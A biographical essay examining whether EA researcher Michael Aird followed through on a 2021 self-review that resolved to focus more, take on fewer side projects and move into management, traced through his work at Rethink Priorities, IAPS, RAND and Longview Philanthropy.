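Aird estimated that he spent about half his time on these questions from late 2020 to late 2021. He read or listened to a series of books on nuclear history and strategy, and Rethink Priorities planned a forecasting tournament with the prediction site Metaculus. He mainly aimed to improve decisions within the EA community, though he also hoped to influence some people outside it. He expected Rethink Priorities to gain knowledge, connections and credibility that would help with later policy work, whatever happened to the nuclear research.

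In March 2022, after most of this research, he published *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* because he thought people in EA were unsure even about what such work was ultimately for. He ranked reducing long-term harm from nuclear war first, gaining career capital and strengthening the EA movement second, and reducing near-term harm below those. He called this ranking a "pretty unstable view". Under the method he taught six months later, a researcher would have tried to settle the goal at the start. But Aird had inherited the project with its questions already chosen, and trying to answer them may have shown him that the goal was unclear.

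He then passed much of the remaining work to others. *Nuclear risk research ideas* (Aird and Aldred, 2022) described projects others could take on, how to approach them and who might be suited to them. He had drafted at least some of these in late 2021. He published one, *Research project idea*, in April 2023 with few updates, partly to give that summer's research fellows something to choose from. He hadn't done the projects himself partly because he lacked time. He was also moving into AI governance, and he had said in 2020 that he found it hard to finish work in a field he was leaving.

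The write-ups do follow his advice about stating confidence. Aird and Aldred wrote at the top of *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons* that they had produced the post fairly quickly and hadn't checked it to RP's usual standard.

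## What did he decide to do differently after his first year, and did he do it?

In a Rethink Priorities thread in November 2021, a reader named Madhav Malhotra asked staff to imagine losing their jobs to someone more effective, and to say what that person would do that they didn't. Aird answered by lightly adapting a list of lessons for himself that he had already written. He had recently spent about two hours reflecting on the longtermist department's first year and what it might do in 2022, and the list came from that.

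He warned that he hadn't written the list for publication and that it left out his successes, so it is probably harsher than his overall opinion of his year. His imagined replacement would have his current strengths and also do everything on the list. He hoped to match that description within about a year, so by roughly November 2022, but he gave no way of measuring most of the items.

### What he resolved

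His first and longest lesson was to focus more. He would probably leave FHI or cut his work there to at most a tenth of a full-time job, and he would turn down any extension of his role as guest manager at the EAIF. He also planned to refuse more side projects, start fewer posts or abandon them sooner, and review other people's documents faster. He wanted to do more "80/20" versions of things, which get most of the value for a small part of the effort.

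He wanted to finish more of what he started, and to a higher standard. He also worried about stress and having no slack. His progress on his main tasks was "slow-ish" even though he worked part of every weekend. So if he suddenly had to fly to Australia because a relative was seriously ill, he would have to drop things he had more or less promised to do.

Working on fewer things at once would help Aird finish most of his posts sooner. Suppose he has four posts to write and each takes two weeks. If he divides his time evenly among them, he finishes all four around the end of week eight. If he writes them one after another, he finishes one every two weeks, and the average finishing time is five weeks. He would also have three finished posts instead of none if an emergency interrupted him at the end of week seven. This example ignores the time lost switching between tasks, which Aird also wanted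 to reduce.

Nobody disputed Aird's list. Malhotra took him to mean that he should pick the right things to work on, and therefore fewer of them, and then get more efficient at those. Aird mostly agreed, but said that working on fewer things was also "a goal in itself", because it would help him become excellent at some of them.

The second lesson was that he should perhaps trust his initial excitement about projects less and learn more from senior people with good judgement and expertise. For example, he should focus on making RP's AI governance work go well, because that meant doing what "Luke" thought was useful and learning from him. "Luke" was presumably Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which had supported RP's move into AI governance. Aird was also glad he had never finished his proposal for a database of research questions.

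He then told himself to pay more attention to scale, and to whether an important decision-maker was likely to act on his work. He thought some people might act on it "in very big ways", but by default he helped whoever was in front of him, or pursued ideas that seemed good to him and might earn karma, the Forum's measure of readers' votes. Elsewhere in the thread, he said he still wanted RP to do a substantial amount of each of three kinds of work: work that a specific client requests, work aimed at decisions that researchers have identified, and work on questions that just seem important.

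In AI governance, the second and third lessons both gave him reason to turn to Muehlhauser, an experienced adviser who also worked for a funder. This was convenient, but a researcher who does what a funder finds useful can't easily tell whether his judgement is improving or he is only learning what the funder likes.

The other lessons were shorter:

| Lesson | What he added |
| --- | --- |
| Follow standard productivity advice, or at least try it | He would work out the details in his meetings with Wildeford, and was trying productivity coaching |
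| Plan projects in less detail | Plans will change in unexpected ways |
| Be more realistic about plans and timelines | "No, really"; management takes longer than expected |
| Form and express more "hot takes", or quick opinions | Get better at it, as well as spending more time on it |
| List ideas and considerations less exhaustively | Nothing |
| Organise posts by concept or importance | He sometimes used alphabetical order, or none |
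| Be stricter about exercise and bedtime | Nothing |
| Aim for a career managing research more than doing it | He had guessed this when he joined and was now more confident |

Answering the same question, Zhang thought someone better at choosing problems could be 50 to 500% more effective than he was, and someone very good at managing their time about 100% more. Faster writing might add 10 to 50%, and he noted that he wrote more slowly than Aird. Another colleague imagined a replacement with many connections to policymakers, more management experience and stronger quantitative skills. Aird's list is mostly about habits and how he spent his time, which makes his goals look more achievable than his colleague's, although habits are hard to change. His "No, really" suggests that he had tried to be realistic before.

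### Did he leave FHI and the EA Infrastructure Fund?

Aird did leave FHI. In a later Forum profile, he listed it among his previous jobs, but he didn't say when he left or whether he first tried working there for a few hours a week.

However, in another answer in the November 2021 thread, he said that when he accepted offers from both RP and FHI in late 2020, he already planned to leave FHI after about a year and work full-time for RP. He said he had been open with everyone about this. His departure is therefore weak evidence that the self-review changed his behaviour.

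His work for the EAIF is a more complicated case. Aird co-wrote the fund's report on its grants from May to August 2021 with Daniel, Shlegeris and others. *May-August 2021* explains that it gives less detail than earlier reports because the managers were short of time. The workload was also growing, from 26 grants in the previous round (EA Infrastructure Fund, *May 2021*, 2021) to 42 from May to August and 68 from September to December. If he had stayed on, the job might well have taken more of his time.

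Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues reported in *September-December 2021* that he stepped down when his term as guest manager ended, but would still occasionally handle applications he was especially well placed to judge, such as those from people he had assessed before. They must have written this after April 2022, because they compared the acceptance rate for those months with that of the following four.

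That probably explains why his profile still called him a guest fund manager when he was co-leading RP's AI governance team, though he may just not have updated it. In a later comment, he described his grant-making for EA Funds, which runs the EAIF, as something he used to do. It isn't clear whether the fund ever offered him an extension, so he may have had nothing to turn down. Either way, he stopped doing the job regularly, which was most of what he intended.

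Daniel and colleagues listed six grants Aird evaluated in his last four months, worth $100,396 in total. The largest was $40,000 for a team trying to get EA-related material into ethics classes in Norway. Others went to an Italian Instagram account about EA and rationality, a service that helps people in EA find mental health support, and a project to check the cost-effectiveness analyses of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of the grants were for small pilots, so these were smaller decisions than the "very big" ones he wanted his work to influence.

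### Did he take on fewer side projects?

Aird made an exception to this resolution in the same thread. He said he had spent about ten hours of his free time over the past few months helping someone who might set up an organisation similar to RP, and expected to continue for at least several more months. His reason was that EA needed more organisations that could grow quickly and well, though people with too many side projects can usually give a good reason for each. He also invited other possible founders to contact him, but said he would usually offer them only quick advice.

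He had much the same problem in his main job, describing his work with Metaculus as a "sprawling series of projects I ended up doing".

His resolution to make shorter lists conflicted somewhat with his view of what he had done well. Zhang suspected that a lot of the research EA needed "just isn't that hard", and Aird agreed, especially if research included collecting or summarising things in one place. He thought such work had probably produced a substantial part of his impact so far, but he said that doing it slowed down other work that needed more specialised skills. Perhaps he should have kept making collections for other people while writing fewer exhaustive lists of considerations in his own documents. He didn't draw that distinction, and in 2022 he was still publishing lists of goals, project ideas and career resources.

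The nuclear project ideas he passed on to other researchers are better evidence that he changed, because handing them over is close to doing an 80/20 version of the work.

His later profile suggests that he still spread his work fairly widely. Aird wrote that he mostly co-led the AI governance team, but also did some nuclear risk research, advised RP's other longtermist team and did "random other stuff". He invited anyone who thought a conversation would be useful to message him. In December 2025, when he offered to talk at length about working at his next employer, he limited the offer to people who reached the final rounds or who seemed obviously promising but needed convincing. He may have become more careful with his time, or hiring may just call for a stricter filter.

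One comment on the profile page bears on several of the smaller lessons. In it, Aird posted his notes from a conversation about what governments should fund if AI systems eventually do most technical safety research. He suggested that paying for more human researchers might become less important, and that it might be better to give a few of the best researchers very large budgets for computing power. He proposed that someone spend one to ten hours on a first attempt at the question, pointing out plausible hypotheses "without properly vetting" them. The comment is a very long nested list with the key takeaways first, and it is the kind of hot take he had resolved to express more often.

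His exercise, bedtime and the results of his productivity coaching are private matters, and he doesn't seem to have reported on them publicly. Outsiders also can't tell whether his timelines became more realistic, because that would require comparing his private plans with when he finished.

### Managing AI governance research

Aird's move into management is easier to trace. RP listed him as a researcher in November 2021 and as a senior research manager by August 2022, well before his deadline. He later co-led the AI governance and strategy team with Amanda El-Dakhakhni.

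RP had good reason to encourage him. Its chief operating officer, Abraham Rowe, said in the Rethink Priorities thread that a shortage of management was probably its biggest staffing constraint. RP had run a large internship programme that summer partly to give its researchers practice in managing people. It had also hired two senior research managers from outside to test whether it could avoid training all its managers itself. Aird had chosen RP largely because he thought he could eventually help with this shortage, so here too the self-review confirmed an existing plan.

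The team's best-documented project from his time as co-lead is the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published in March 2023. An intermediate goal is one worth achieving mainly because it makes a good final outcome more likely. One example from the survey was increasing US or UK government spending on making AI systems more reliable and easier to understand. Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it believed knew the field, to increase "strategic clarity", or agreement and understanding about what the field should be trying to do.

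The survey fits Aird's second lesson, to rely less on his own excitement, very well because it asked a large part of a small field how excited they were about particular goals. It also fits the third, because a funder choosing between policies could use the answers directly. But unless the respondents gave their independent impressions, their agreement may be weaker evidence than their number suggests.

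People wanted to read the results. In a comment that appears to be about this survey, Aird said that readers at first had to request access to the report, and that he had approved every request, generally within a day. He later opened it to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks and benefits, and partly because the folder had reached its limit for individual sharing. We can't tell from the wide readership whether the survey changed any funder's or official's decisions, which was the test he had set himself in 2021.

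### After Rethink Priorities

Aird later co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that appears to have grown out of the team he co-led. He was its co-director until November 2023, according to the IAPS page on him. RP is the institute's fiscal sponsor, so IAPS operates under RP's charitable status. IAPS says that RP's operations department supports it and that it answers to RP's board. Aird therefore probably left RP in November 2023 too, about three years after he joined, though RP's page on him gives no date.

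He moved to RAND, a large American policy research organisation, as a technology and security policy fellow, and later became an associate director of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. According to Longview's page on Aird, he joined the centre's predecessor in its early months and helped it grow to more than 100 people. That is many more than all of RP had in 2021, but the page doesn't show how many people he managed or how much of the growth was due to him.

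In December 2025 he wrote that he would soon join "LV", meaning Longview Philanthropy, as AI Program Director. Longview advises major donors and also makes grants from its own funds. He must have started by June 2026, when Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026), an advertisement for one to three new grant-makers, named him as programme director. He is still an adviser to IAPS and is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The MATS page on Aird lists him as a board member of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. It is hard to say whether these extra roles break his resolution to focus, because such roles can take anything from a few hours a year to a day a week. But they are all in the same field as his job, whereas in 2021 he was dividing his time between nuclear research, AI governance and general EA grants.

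Since 2021, Aird has moved towards management, as he said he would, but away from managing research. The duties in Longview's *AI Programme Director* (2025) include setting the strategy for AI grants, managing the grant-makers, checking their recommendations and advising donors. So he has returned to the grant-making he passed over in October 2021, now with several years of management experience.

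The new job also fits his resolution to pay more attention to scale. In 2025, before he arrived, Longview directed more than $60 million across all its causes, over twice its 2024 total. If he influences even a tenth of that amount each year, it would be about 20 times the annualized value of the grants he evaluated in his last four months at the EAIF.
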